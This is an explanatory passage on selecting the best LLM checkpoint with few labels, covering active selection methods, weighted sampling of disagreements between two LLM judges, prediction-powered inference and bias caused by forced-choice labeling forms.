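*Active Model Selection for Large Language Models* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) presents LLM Selector, a method that automates this kind of choice. LLM Selector tracks the probability that each candidate is the best. It uses simple models of word sequences to estimate how each candidate would do against a baseline on each unlabeled prompt, then requests a verdict on the prompt expected to reduce the uncertainty most. It updates the probabilities after each verdict.

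Compared with the best alternative strategy, LLM Selector needed 58% fewer labels to find the best model every time on Arena-Hard, 50% fewer on a medical test and 40% fewer on MT-Bench. On the other three datasets, it needed about as many. GPT-4 supplied the labels for the text datasets, and Prometheus-Vision, a model trained to judge answers about images, supplied the rest, so none came from people. The experiments therefore show how to find the model the judge ranks first with fewer calls to the judge. If bias leads the judge to rank the wrong model first, the method will select that model.

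The same group's later method, SELECT-LLM, uses reference answers. It chooses the prompt on which the likeliest winners' answers differ most, by minimizing

the sum over all pairs of models of P(first is best) × P(second is best) × similarity of their answers

Labeling a prompt doesn't help a developer choose between two models that give the same answer to it. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, report that SELECT-LLM needed 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the best alternative on 23 datasets. They say the study does not cover human preferences or LLM judges. The candidates were also mostly different models rather than checkpoints from one run, which will disagree less often.

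Active selection picks unusually divisive prompts, so the average score on them is unrepresentative. To report a win rate as well as pick a winner, a developer needs a separate random sample or a correction for how the method chose the prompts. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to rankings in which earlier verdicts determine which models people compare next.

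### Labeling every disagreement and a sample of agreements

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra et al., 2026) used a simpler design to choose a judge for a study of compressed language models in finance. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 both checked 3,000 responses and agreed on 91.6% of them. One of the researchers then labeled all 252 disagreements and 252 of the agreements without seeing either judge's verdict.

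Half of the labeled cases were disagreements, compared with 8.4% of all responses, so a plain average would have made both judges look much worse than they were. The researchers therefore weighted each group by its share of all responses, counting each labeled agreement as about 11 responses and each disagreement as one. After weighting, DeepSeek matched the human on 91.4% of verdicts and Claude on 90.0%.

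This design is efficient because there are only two possible verdicts, so when the judges agree, they are either both right or both wrong. Only their disagreements can show which judge is more accurate, and the researchers labeled all of those. They also labeled 252 agreements, which revealed mistakes that the judges shared. The published percentages imply that both judges were wrong on roughly 5–6% of the responses they agreed on, and that these shared mistakes make up more than half of DeepSeek's errors.

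The labels came from a single researcher, so they include that person's mistakes. The team also rescored every compressed model with Claude. Scores rose by 4 to 15 points, but every significant difference between the sets of text used to guide compression stayed significant and in the same direction.

A developer can apply the same design to two checkpoints by dividing the prompts according to whether the judge gives the checkpoints different verdicts. Suppose it does so on 1,000 of 5,000 prompts, and people label 250 prompts from each group. If people put checkpoint 8 ahead by 8 points in the first group and by 0.5 points in the second, its estimated lead is

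0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2 points

An unweighted average would have given 4.25. Li tried oversampling the tasks on which a judge's two verdicts differed. With 80 labeled tasks, this narrowed the average interval from 15.8 points to 14.6, a smaller reduction than weighted PPI achieved with a random sample.

Careful sampling can also help validate the judge itself. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues) tested seven ways of choosing examples for people to label. The best improved the precision of a standard measure of agreement by up to 41% over random sampling.

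### When the labeling form creates the bias

PPI moves the judge's score towards the labels people recorded, including any distortion caused by the labeling form. Suppose two checkpoints' answers are equally acceptable on 30% of prompts, but the form requires a winner and people tend to pick the longer answer. The corrected score will then be higher for checkpoints that write longer answers, and collecting more labels will make the score more precise without removing this bias.

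Guerdan and colleagues raise this concern about PPI. They also tested a related problem, using five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. When they chose a judge by its agreement with a single forced answer per comment, it performed 34% worse than the judge they chose after allowing for several reasonable answers. They suggest letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, or adding an option such as "maybe". When raters compare checkpoints, the equivalent is to let them call a tie.
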